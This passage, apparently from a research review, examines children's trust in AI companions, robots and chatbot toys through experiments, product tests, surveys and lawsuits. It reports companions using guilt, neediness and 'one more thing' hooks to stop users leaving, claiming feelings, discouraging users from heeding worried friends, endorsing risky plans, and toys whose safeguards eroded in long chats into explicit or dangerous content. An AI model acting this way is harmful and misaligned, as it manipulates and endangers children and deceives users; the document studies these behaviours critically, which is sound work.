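The doll influenced children's judgments on the first test but failed to get most of them to open the box early on the second. Children who heard its opinions switched from "not OK" to "OK" more often than the control group did. The adult had a stronger effect overall, but clearly shifted answers only about conventions, while the doll clearly shifted answers only about moral wrongs. Of the eight children who opened the box early, six were with the adult. Most children with the doll rejected its suggestions to the end, and one boy moved the box away and told the doll, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty."

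The moral result rests on very little evidence. Only 12 children heard the doll, and there were only two moral questions. The median number of moral answers changed was zero, which suggests that a minority of the children produced the effect. The difference from the control group was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), in a study that made several such comparisons. Some children may have been testing how the doll would react. After it approved of teasing, one child stared at it, answered "Not OK", and then agreed with it on the next three questions.

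The doll's failure with the box is also weak evidence that it can't persuade children. Even if it could persuade one child in four, it would persuade nobody in a group of eight about one time in ten. The children also seem to have treated it as a younger child who needed to learn the rules. Williams and colleagues expect that a machine would have more influence if it had an adult's voice or the child had known it for longer. A chatbot can have an adult's voice and talk with a child for months, so the doll's failure gives little reason to think a chatbot would fail too.

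### What children tell a robot

In the staged-event study that HEUNI described, children talked more to language models than to human interviewers, but they had nothing private to protect. Other researchers have asked children about secrets or painful experiences. In an early experiment, Bethel and colleagues gave 41 children aged 4 and 5 a secret to keep, then had a NAO robot and an adult each encourage them to reveal it. According to Williams and colleagues, the children were as willing to tell the robot as the adult and needed similar amounts of prompting. Wood, Dautenhahn and colleagues call the experiment's quantitative results inconclusive in *Robot-Mediated Interviews* (2013). In their own study, 21 children aged 7 to 9 talked about a school talent event with a child-sized robot and with a man, a week apart, and behaved much the same with both.

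Bullying can be hard for children to discuss with an adult. In *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying*, Bethel and colleagues (2016) had either a robot or a person interview each of 60 children aged 8 to 12. Nine of the children said someone had bullied them in the past month. The two groups' answers differed little. Children were more likely to tell the robot than the person that other pupils got teased about their looks. But one difference among many questions could easily be chance, and it concerned other children's experiences, not their own.

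Children seem to expect different treatment from a robot than from a human. *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) reports what 142 children aged 8 to 17 thought of the robot or human who had just interviewed them about bullying. The human interviewers read from a hidden screen, so they followed the same script as the robot.

| Share of children who said the interviewer... | Human | Robot |
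|---|---|---|
| understood how they felt | 85% | 63% |
| could give helpful advice about a problem | 98% | 85% |
| could hear things they couldn't tell other people | 38% | 55% |

The last difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09). But when children explained their answers, those who had met a robot were reliably more likely to say that it would keep what they told it private or would not judge them. In fact, the robot could not keep anything private, because two researchers in another room were listening, watching through three cameras and choosing everything it said. The children knew that someone was recording them, and a few realized that what they said might not stay private. One held back because "it's a robot and I don't know where it was going to". The 85% who thought the robot could advise them did so even though it had only asked questions and listened.

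In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (Abbasi and colleagues, 2022), a University of Cambridge team studied low mood and anxiety in 28 children aged 8 to 13. Each child spent 45 minutes with a NAO robot, which asked about happy and sad memories and read out standard questionnaires. The children and their parents had already filled in one of the questionnaires online. Children with signs of low wellbeing gave more negative answers to the robot, while those who seemed to be doing well gave more positive ones. The researchers concluded that the robot was better at identifying problems than either the children's or the parents' online answers. Sarah Collins (2022) reported on the university's website that some children also told the robot things they had not shared in person or online.

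That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The researchers grouped the children by their answers to a mood questionnaire the robot gave, then found that the robot's other questionnaire separated those groups best. A child who felt gloomy that afternoon would have given gloomy answers to both, whoever asked. No adult asked the same questions aloud, so the study also can't show that children told the robot more than they would have told a person. One of the researchers says in Collins's article that other studies have found children more likely to tell a robot than an adult that they were bullied, but the 2016 bullying study gives that claim little support.

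A later study makes it less likely that novelty explains the children's openness. In *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions with a Social Robot* (Abbasi, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 40 children talked to the robot by video call three times over three to six weeks. Their opinion of it improved or stayed the same, and girls thought more highly of it as a confidante than boys did.

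Children could benefit if they do tell machines things they hide from adults. Abbasi and colleagues cite official figures that about one child in five aged 8 to 16 has a probable mental disorder, and note that children may hide their feelings from adults they see as authority figures. They propose that a robot could pass worrying answers to a specialist so that the child gets support early. The benefit therefore depends on who learns what the child has said. In the Cambridge study, a parent and members of the research team were watching from the next room. A child who tells a commercial companion that she can't sleep for worry may be just as open, but perhaps nobody who could help her will find out.

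### Requests for help and advertising

In few experiments from 2025 and 2026 does an AI system try to persuade a child, sell her something or ask her for something. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to how companions behave. One hundred children aged 6 to 10 played a treasure-hunting game beside a small robot that used a language model to talk. Every two minutes the robot announced a problem, such as its camera disconnecting. It asked half of the children for help and told the others it would guess. Half of each group also heard it express feelings, as in "This makes me so scared."

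Afterwards the children rated the robot from 0 to 3. Those it had asked for help trusted it more (2.72 against 2.43), meaning they thought it more honest and trustworthy. When the robot expressed feelings, asking for help also made children feel closer to it (2.56 against 2.06) and more eager to play with it again (2.60 against 1.92), but asking had no clear effect on closeness when the robot used neutral language. Across all groups, the children's trust in the robot after about 15 minutes was not measurably different from their trust in a close friend, though they felt closer to the friend.

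Admitting a weakness is usually a good sign in a person, because it hurts their pride a little and gives the listener a chance to check. But the researchers had staged the robot's problems, and it expressed fear because its software was instructed to. An AI companion that says it will be lonely if the child logs off is making the same kind of appeal. At the end of the experiment, the robot asked every child to fetch its charging pad, and those who had heard it plead were no more likely to do so than the others. This was a weak test of obedience, because the pad was partly hidden and older children were better at getting it.

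Advertising is the largest gap in these experiments. Vollmer and colleagues asked in 2018 whether people would comply more with a robot's product recommendations than with ordinary advertisements. DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues (2022), in *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots*, studied what children think of such advertising rather than whether it works on them.

The evidence on adults is better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot merely listed those products first, which was not clearly more than with an ordinary search page. When people knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain products, more than half still chose one of them. Sales did not clearly differ between the conditions, so the chatbot influenced which product people picked more than whether they bought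 anything. A warning that protects adults so little may not protect a ten-year-old much either, but nobody seems to have tested this on children.

### Limits on what researchers may test

Ethics rules keep these experiments mild. Williams and colleagues thought it wrong to train a child to mislead another child, so they used an adult as the doll's human counterpart, even though using an adult weakened the comparison. During the bullying interviews, a researcher watched, ready to step in if a child became upset, and parents received details of psychological services. After the line test in Plymouth, the experimenter told the children that the robots had been trying to trick them.

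Researchers can still stage a request that looks dangerous but ends safely. Mou and colleagues did this by having a stranger invite kindergarten children out to a car. A similar test could measure whether children give an address or a parent's bank card to a chatbot that has sent them friendly messages for a week, if the researchers discard whatever the children reveal.

No ethics committee would approve an experiment in which a companion encouraged a depressed 14-year-old to hide self-harm from her parents, or spent months making itself her only confidant. Because nobody can run such experiments, the lack of experimental proof that companions cause serious harm is not evidence that they are safe. Researchers can only pose as children to see how the products respond, or study what has already happened to real users.

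## Tests of companion apps and AI toys on sale

In most product tests, researchers only use a companion and record its replies. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, also tested the replies on people. They focused on the moment when a user says goodbye, because the user's wish to leave then conflicts with the company's interest in longer sessions.

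### Replies to a goodbye

The researchers tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times for each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation every time, and recorded the replies to the farewells. Two of them classified the replies separately and rarely disagreed.

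Companions replied manipulatively to 59% of the goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Those on Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

After exchanging four messages with a stranger, some of the companions told her that they needed her or existed only for her. People usually get upset about someone leaving only after they have become attached, which takes time.

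Responsibility for such lines is harder to assign. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A possessive reply could come from a persona that someone wrote for romantic role-play rather than from a company's plan to keep people online. But the company still decides what its characters may say, and Flourish's record shows that a companion can let users leave.

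De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of real chats and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If people said goodbye equally often in the five apps, manipulative replies would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. People who talked longest would see them most often, because farewells were more common in long conversations.

### How long people stayed

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults with an average age of 42 talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could press a prominent button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the results and how common each kind of reply was among the apps' manipulative replies.

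| Kind of reply | Share in the apps | Wording in the experiment (part) | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 s | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 0.98 |
| Hurt at being left | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 s | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 s | 1.46 |
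| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 98 s | 3.60 |
| Restraint | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 63 s | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | – | – |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim that they raised engagement by up to 14 times fits the number of messages better than the time spent, which rose about sixfold at most. Part of the effect may come from ordinary conversation. A user told there is "one more thing" has to write back to learn what it is, while "take care" needs no answer. A friendly question about the user's evening might also have kept people talking, and comparing it with the manipulative replies would show how much the manipulation itself added.

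The two most common kinds of reply to a goodbye in the apps were also the two that kept people online for the shortest time. If companies had tuned these replies to keep people online, we would expect the opposite. This makes it more likely that many of the replies came from the personas or from the models' training on human dialogue, but the company gains from the longer session either way.

The adults' answers to a questionnaire suggested that they stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply and out of anger after the others, rather than for enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. The person repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and was polite about it in 43%. Some kept talking out of politeness, as they would with a person, and one reassured the companion that "You have been more than enough".

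A second experiment, with 1,160 other adults, compared people who had chatted for 5 minutes with people who had chatted for 15. The "one more thing" reply was equally effective at keeping both groups in the chat, so its effect does not depend on a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that appeals to guilt kept anyone in the chat, but those appeals might depend on a relationship, and 15 minutes is little time to form one.

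In a third experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and judged the company behind it. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Because that reply also works best, companies have the least commercial reason to drop it.

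Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with children. Adults tended to find the needy replies irritating, but in the treasure-hunting game, children aged 6 to 10 felt closer to a robot that expressed fear and asked for help. Such pleas might therefore work better on children than on adults. However, most of the children with the Cayla doll ignored it when it urged them to open the box.

### Claims to feel and to be real

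Some testers have used child accounts or typed what a child might say, unlike the goodbye study, in which GPT-4o did not pretend to be a child. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, has assessed both companion apps and toys. In the tests for its report *Social AI Companions*, companions often claimed that they were real, had feelings, and ate or slept. The organisation concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. The report gives examples of what the companions did but no rates, so its findings cannot be compared with the percentages in the goodbye study.

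Toys for much younger children made similar claims. Common Sense Media tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using prepared questions and free play on accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked talking as much as the tester did, it answered, "Not as much as I like you." When a tester raised a worry about overuse, Bondu replied, "I'm real as your friend". A child can't easily tell whether that means the toy is alive or only that it is a good friend.

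A few months earlier, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, also found that AI toys sometimes discouraged users from ending a conversation. The group bought four toys and fully tested three: Miko 3; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy. The fourth could not hold an internet connection. Miko 3 said it would feel "very sad" if the researcher went away. Grok answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun instead. At other times, both toys let the researcher leave without objecting.

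Miko 3 also has a face on a screen. When a researcher asked, "Can I go now?", it looked scared, put its hands to its face and rocked its body. Emotional expression was the cue that most increased the number of coins children entrusted to a robot, and Miko 3 displayed it when the researcher asked to leave. The maker's website advertised the robot as "Built to be your new best friend."

Some responses could keep a child from leaving without appealing to feelings. When a researcher told Miko 3, "I want to play with my friends," it played a nursery rhyme with a music video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether it was designed to do that. It may have mistaken the sentence for a request for a song, as it did with a tester's remark in Common Sense Media's assessment. The video would distract a child just as much either way.

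Language models differ in how readily they act like a close friend. In the CARACAS project (2026), Akshi Kumar of Goldsmiths, University of London, and Saurabh Raj Sangwan sent several widely used chat systems messages that a young person might write, including "You're the only one who understands me" and "Will you always be here for me?" They rated whether each system kept clear boundaries and pointed the user towards parents, teachers or other adults (Goldsmiths, *How do AI chatbots respond to children's emotional vulnerability?*).

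Some systems behaved like tools and kept their boundaries, while others behaved like emotionally immersive companions. The university's summary does not name the systems or give their scores, so parents cannot use it to choose between products. Different systems responded differently to the same message expressing loneliness, which suggests that immersive replies are a design choice. Kumar also concludes that these systems can shape how young people form trust, but that claim needs evidence from young people, and the project tested only the systems.

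One of the CARACAS messages asked for "advice my parents don't need to know". This comes close to a test of secrecy, but the summary does not include the systems' replies. A companion that promises secrecy imitates a friend who keeps a confidence from spreading, yet a company's servers may store what the child tells it. Curio, for example, states that it keeps transcripts of conversations with its Grok toy for 90 days, and parents can read them. That access is useful to a worried parent, but a child who has heard the toy call itself her buddy may not expect it.

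### Knowing, remembering and agreeing

The toys also gave wrong answers confidently. In Common Sense Media's tests, Bondu wrongly named iron instead of neon as the most abundant element in the Milky Way with an atomic number of at least 10. Preschoolers lost trust in a confident speaker who said that whales live in the ground, because they knew this was false. Few children or parents would notice the mistake about iron, so the toy would lose no trust.

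A toy that remembers what a child has told it can seem to have listened and cared. Common Sense Media counts remembering earlier conversations and frequently using the child's name among the features that build attachment. But some toys remember little. When a member of Murray and colleagues' team told Miko 3 that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what it was, the robot did not know. In a special chat mode, it remembered such details for only a few exchanges. The team noted that forgetting might make the toy less engaging, but that it also left fewer ways for inappropriate topics to come up.

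Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that some online listings advertise toys with a newer feature, the ability to copy a family member's voice. In the experiment with a known and an unknown teacher, 3-year-olds kept trusting the teacher they knew even after she made mistakes. Children might give some of that trust to a toy with their grandmother's voice on the first day, but the listings are only advertisements, and nobody has tested whether children respond to the copy as they would to her.

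Companions also tend to agree with their users. In the tests for *Social AI Companions*, they readily supported teenagers who talked about dropping out of school or moving out without a plan. When a tester mentioned that real friends were worried about the time spent with the companion, it discouraged the tester from listening to them. A friend's approval is useful evidence about a plan because a friend sometimes disapproves. If a companion approves of nearly everything, its approval is little evidence that a plan is good, but a teenager who has heard it only once or twice cannot know this.

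A toy's agreement can be dangerous even in a cheerful conversation about play. A tester with an account set to age 8 told Miko 3 that she liked jumping from high things, and the toy praised diving boards. When she said that she jumped from her bunk and asked where else she could jump, it suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and told her to be safe. A careful adult would also tell her to be safe, so the phrase might reassure a child that someone had thought about the danger.

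### Safeguards that weaken during a conversation

Children treat past accuracy as a reason for trust, so a toy that has behaved well so far seems to deserve some. In PIRG's 2025 test, how a toy behaved early in a conversation was a poor guide to how it behaved later. At first, Miko 3, Grok and Kumma all tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence or to send the researcher to an adult. Over conversations of ten minutes to an hour, Miko 3 and Grok continued to do so, but Kumma discussed explicit sexual topics in detail and introduced new ones. It also said "safety first, little buddy" and then explained how to light a match.

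OpenAI, whose model ran the bear by default, had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is dangerous for a child because a long conversation also gives her more reasons to trust the toy. A parent who tries the toy for five minutes before handing it over would see it only when its safeguards work best.

When a Common Sense Media tester posing as an 8-year-old made statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for a parent. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging it.

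OpenAI first pointed Murray and colleagues to its usage policies, which require businesses that use its models to "keep minors safe". After PIRG's report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and, as The National (2025) reports, changed the bear after an internal safety audit.

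PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and Daily Voice describes the results. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

Alilo's bunny had also failed the previous year. The company told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG judged that any fixes were not enough. Kumma's improvement suggests that a maker can repair such a toy within a year. Its maker, FoloToy, had lost access to OpenAI's models and a season of good publicity at the same time, so it is unclear what prompted the repair.

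More than 155 child safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey the law and supports industry-wide efforts to add suitable guardrails. eBay said it continually reviews its policies and works with regulators. Neither company agreed to the suspension in the statements Daily Voice quoted.

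Testers can't see a company's internal safeguards by chatting with its product. For *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Australia's eSafety regulator used its legal powers to question Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi about their safeguards between July and September 2025. Only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected messages about self-harm. Chub AI did not look for such messages, and neither it nor Nomi had staff dedicated to safety.

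When a person listens warmly to a girl talking about hurting herself, that warmth usually means they will try to get her help. Three of these apps offered companionship without even showing her where to find help. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi also reported no robust way of telling users during a chat that they were talking to an AI, though Nomi watermarked material from its free version.

The regulator's evidence consists of the companies' own answers, so it is more useful for identifying missing safeguards than for judging how well the existing ones work. Some of the companies did not know how well their own safeguards worked. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its detection tools, and Nomi had stopped recording them for some of its tools.

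All four companies made or promised changes after receiving the notices, and eSafety welcomed them. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Character.AI removed its chat function for under-18s there. Chai ended free chat for Australians and told eSafety it was introducing a system to redirect messages about self-harm. Nomi promised better age checks.

Chai's results also show why a single test is not enough to rank these products. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five apps that produced any, but it did not refer users to help for self-harm.

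### From a tester's chat to a child's

A test shows what a system can say, but not how often children hear it or whether they believe it. The most quotable figure from the toy tests, 27%, is easy to mistake for that frequency. It is the share of the toys' replies that Common Sense Media rated unsuitable for children in its assessment. Common Sense Media contrasted it with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concluded that the true rate was much higher.

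Those percentages measure different things. The 27% is a share of replies to adults who were partly trying to get unsuitable replies. The 4% is a share of parents, who don't hear most of the conversations, and another 33% of the parents were unsure. A child who only asks for jokes and animal noises might go a year without an unsuitable reply, while another might hear one every week and never mention it. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary child hears an unsuitable reply, which is what a parent would want to know.

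The results of these tests depend as much on what testers ask as on how they count the answers. Murray and colleagues say a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the words they used when testing Kumma. They also say the toys often answered the same question differently on different occasions, so the published conversations are only a sample. The goodbye study avoids part of this problem by repeating its procedure 200 times for each app. Toy testers could similarly ask each toy the same everyday questions 20 times and publish every result.

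Adult testers may also miss problems that children would encounter. When adults spoke to Miko 3, it sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the title of a violent video game, and started talking about the game, even with the user's age set to 5. Common Sense Media warns that speech recognition can perform differently with children's developing voices, so a 4-year-old might trigger errors that no tester has found.

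Exposure also depends on which products children use. In eSafety's survey, Character.AI was the most popular companion among Australians aged 10 to 17, but only 5% had ever used it. Character.AI's characters gave manipulative goodbyes less than half as often as PolyBuzz's. The 37% figure counts each app equally, so it could be well above or below the rate a typical child encounters. Surveys and the records of lawsuits against some of these companies better reflect how children actually use companions.

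The tests also don't show whether children believe a companion that says it is sad. Many of the UK teenagers who confided in AI companions did not think the machines could feel, so disbelief may not protect them much. Young children who own a Miko 3 may be less sceptical, but no tester has asked a 5-year-old whether she thinks the robot will really be sad when she leaves.

### Seven features and the signs they imitate

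Experiments described earlier suggest that some features of these products could affect a child's trust. The only evidence about other features comes from testers' conversations with the products. For each feature, the table gives the strongest evidence that it could affect a child's trust or, where nobody has studied that, the strongest evidence that products have it.

| Feature | Sign it imitates | Strongest evidence | Where it comes from |
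|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of feeling | Care and goodwill | Adolescents felt closer to a chatbot with a relational style (Kim, Xie and Yang) | Children aged 11 to 15, reading written chats |
| Promises of secrecy | Discretion | Children who met a robot more often said it would keep things private or not judge them (Henkel and colleagues) | Children aged 8 to 17, but the robot made no such promise |
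| Claims to be human or qualified | A human mind, or training | Companions often claimed to be real and to eat or sleep (Common Sense Media) | Tests alone, and only for claims to be human |
| Confident wrong answers | Knowledge | Preschoolers slightly preferred the more confident of two speakers | Children, with human speakers; tests alone for toys |
| Agreement with the user | A friend's honest approval | Companions backed plans to drop out of school or move out (Common Sense Media) | Tests alone |
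| Memory of personal details | Attention and familiarity | Children aged 5 to 6 agreed more often to go with a stranger who knew their parents' names (Mou and colleagues) | Children, with a human stranger |
| Pressure to stay | Attachment | Adults stayed up to six times as long after a manipulative goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | Adults |

Claims to be qualified have the least evidence of any item in the table. PIRG had earlier tested chatbot "therapists" on Character.AI, and Murray and colleagues mention that safeguards also weakened in long conversations with them. The label "therapist" suggests training that the software does not have. The preference for relevant experts among 5-year-olds suggests that many young people would follow a "therapist's" advice more readily than the same advice from a character with no title, which would be easy to test.

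Researchers could also repeat the goodbye experiment with children, at little risk to them. The most effective reply kept adults in the conversation for less than two minutes, and few ten-year-olds would be upset if the companion promised "one more thing" and then told a joke. If the children stayed much longer than the adults, or stayed because they felt sorry for the companion, that would be direct evidence that a feature already on sale works on the people it is most likely to harm.

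## Surveys and court records of real use

Researchers and regulators have used surveys to try to estimate how many children use AI companions. Much of the evidence on what happens to a child who talks to one for months comes from lawsuits, in which families and state governments describe what happened to particular children. Product tests can't show either of these things. Surveys can estimate how common a behaviour is, but they rarely show what caused it. A lawsuit may document severe harm without showing how many other children suffered anything similar.

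### How many children use companions

In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI companion at least once. eSafety's figure for Australian children was 8%, and 9% of young UK chatbot users told Ofcom they had used one for company. Most of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted, as with McStay's high UK figure.

eSafety had children pick the products they had used from a list, and its researchers sorted those products by how companies marketed them. ChatGPT therefore counted as an assistant even if a child talked to it every night about being lonely. Common Sense Media described companions as digital friends or characters that a person can text or talk with at any time, and a general chatbot could fit that description if a teenager used it for personal conversations. Ofcom's figure depends on what children used a chatbot for, whatever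 kind of product it was.

The definition affects the figures even within eSafety's own sample. Of the Australian children, 78% had used an assistant, and half of those had used it for a personal or social reason. That is about 39% of all the children, nearly five times the share who had used a product marketed as a companion. The table also converts other figures that the surveys reported as shares of users into shares of all children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) provides the overall rate of chatbot use for the UK.

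| Survey | Children | What counted | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| McStay's team | UK, 13 to 18 | Using a companion, including general chatbots | around 79% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 13 to 17 | Using a "digital friend" or character | 72% |
| eSafety | Australia, 10 to 17 | Using an assistant for a personal or social reason | about 39% |
| eSafety | Australia, 10 to 17 | Talking to an assistant or companion about feelings or challenges | about 17% |
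| eSafety | Australia, 10 to 17 | Using a product marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Ofcom | UK, 8 to 17 | Using a chatbot for company or as someone to talk to | about 7% |

The 39% probably overstates companionship, because the personal uses included asking about physical health, which a child might otherwise have typed into a search engine. The 8% is too low, because it leaves out everyone who confides in ChatGPT. The 17% who had talked about their feelings or challenges may be the most useful of the Australian figures for studying social trust, though it doesn't distinguish children who did this once from those who do it every night.

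### What children tell them

Among the Australian children who had used either kind of tool, 29% said they had been looking for personal support or connection, but 54% had used one for a personal or social purpose. This included 33% who had asked what to do in a situation and 20% who had asked about their mental health or wellbeing. Part of the difference may come from how the two questions were worded. The difference also suggests that some children who come for help with homework end up asking about their lives, so a child's first reason for using a chatbot doesn't reliably predict what she will later tell it.

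Of these users, 32% had shared personal data or potentially sensitive information, such as photos of themselves or their friends (20%) or secrets (12%). This means roughly one in ten Australian children has told a chatbot a secret. About half of the UK teenagers in McStay's survey had confided something important or serious. The two figures may still describe similar behaviour, because the UK teenagers were older and something serious, such as a worry about exams, isn't necessarily a secret.

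eSafety also asked about bad experiences, and 13% of users said that a tool had attempted to control them in some way. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to counting manipulation, but it can include only the attempts that children noticed. A child who stayed online because her companion sounded sad might remember only that she had wanted to stay. Another 6% reported harmful advice. About half (52%) weren't sure whether the tools they used had any way to report a problem.

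eSafety drew the sample from an online panel whose members agree to take surveys, and recruited the children through their parents. It warns that children may under-report their use of companions, for example to hide it from a parent. Companion users made up 8% of the 1,950 children, or about 156, so the findings about them come from a small group.

### Which children rely on them most

In eSafety's survey, use of AI companions was more common among children with a disability, particularly those with a mental health diagnosis, and among teenagers who were not heterosexual. Both groups were also more likely to have talked to an assistant or companion about their feelings.

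Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, found a similar pattern in *Me, Myself & AI* (2025), which surveyed 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17. It counted children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. Of the children who used chatbots, 40% had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, compared with 50% of the vulnerable users. Vulnerable users were also more likely to say that talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend (50%, compared with 35% of all users) and that they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to (23%, compared with 12%).

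Each child answered these surveys only once, so the results can't show whether chatbots made children lonelier or lonely children turned to chatbots. The answer about having nobody else partly supports the second explanation, at least for the children who chose it. Those children would also lose more than others if a safeguard simply took the chatbot away.

### Stated trust and trust in action

Surveys of trust seem to conflict as much as surveys of use do, but the difference may come from how the answers are grouped. In McStay's survey, 53% of the UK teenagers had moderate to complete trust in companions' information and advice. In Common Sense Media's survey, half of the American teenagers distrusted it and about 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely, which leaves roughly 27% who trusted it somewhat. The last two groups add up to 50%, close to the British figure, so the British and American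 teenagers may hold much the same views.

Even an accurate figure for how much children say they trust chatbots would not predict what a child does. A questionnaire asks about chatbots in general, when nothing is at stake. A girl who wants to know at eleven at night whether a friend's message was an insult has to weigh the chatbot's answer against whatever else is available, which may be nothing. Most of the Swedish children who were offered a choice between ChatGPT and a parent, for example, said that ChatGPT could make mistakes and then took most of their factual questions to it.

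A child can also have one kind of trust in a chatbot without the other. A teenager may tick "distrust" on a survey because she has caught a chatbot making up facts, and still tell it about her parents' separation because she feels listened to and isn't asking it for facts. Internet Matters found that 40% of users reported no concerns about a chatbot's advice, but that doesn't show how many followed it. A better survey would ask children about the last piece of advice a chatbot gave them, whether they checked it with anyone and what they did next. These questions would be about behaviour, although children would still forget some details and misreport others.

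### The families' lawsuits against Character.AI

Court records describe individual children's behavior over months in far more detail than surveys do. The first widely known case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Garcia alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

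Garcia (2025) said in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, to gain trust and to keep children engaged by replacing the people in their lives. If she is right, the features that made her son trust the companion also drew him away from anyone who could have helped.

Other families then sued. A complaint filed in Texas in December 2024 also named the company's founders and Google. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports three more complaints over two days in September 2025. The parents of Juliana Peralta, who had died, filed one of them. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven families had sued over suicides or mental health harms by October 2026.

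Character Technologies argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covered its chatbots' words. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss most of Garcia's claims on that ground. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish that it was. Google said it was a separate company and had played no part in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

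Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that in January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. The Garcia case was settled and dismissed in October 2026, according to Jones. No jury heard the evidence. The settlements are weak evidence either way about what caused the deaths, because a company may settle if it expects to lose, or if a trial would be expensive and badly damage its reputation even if it won.

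The saved chats in such cases are stronger evidence than the legal arguments around them because they preserve the companion's exact words. A complete log could show whether a companion claimed to love a child, asked him to stay or pointed him towards help, but not what he would have done without it. He might have turned to the companion because he was already in distress, just as the more anxious adolescents in Kim's study tended to prefer the chatbot that said it cared.

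The number of lawsuits is also almost no evidence of how many children companions have harmed, because most families of a harmed child would never sue, and some might never learn that a chatbot was involved. So although only seven families sued and more than 2.1 million American accounts are registered to minors, we can't conclude that harm is rare.

### The states' complaints

State governments have made broader claims about the product's design. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. According to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, Kentucky's main allegations are that the platform exposed children to sexual content, violence and self-harm, that its age checks and parental controls were ineffective,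 and that the company misled parents about the risks.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine took Character.AI to court over chatbots that posed as doctors. Texas investigated mental health claims that its attorney general considered misleading, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026). Attorneys general from many states say that users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters, but those users might have told a character called "friend" the same things.

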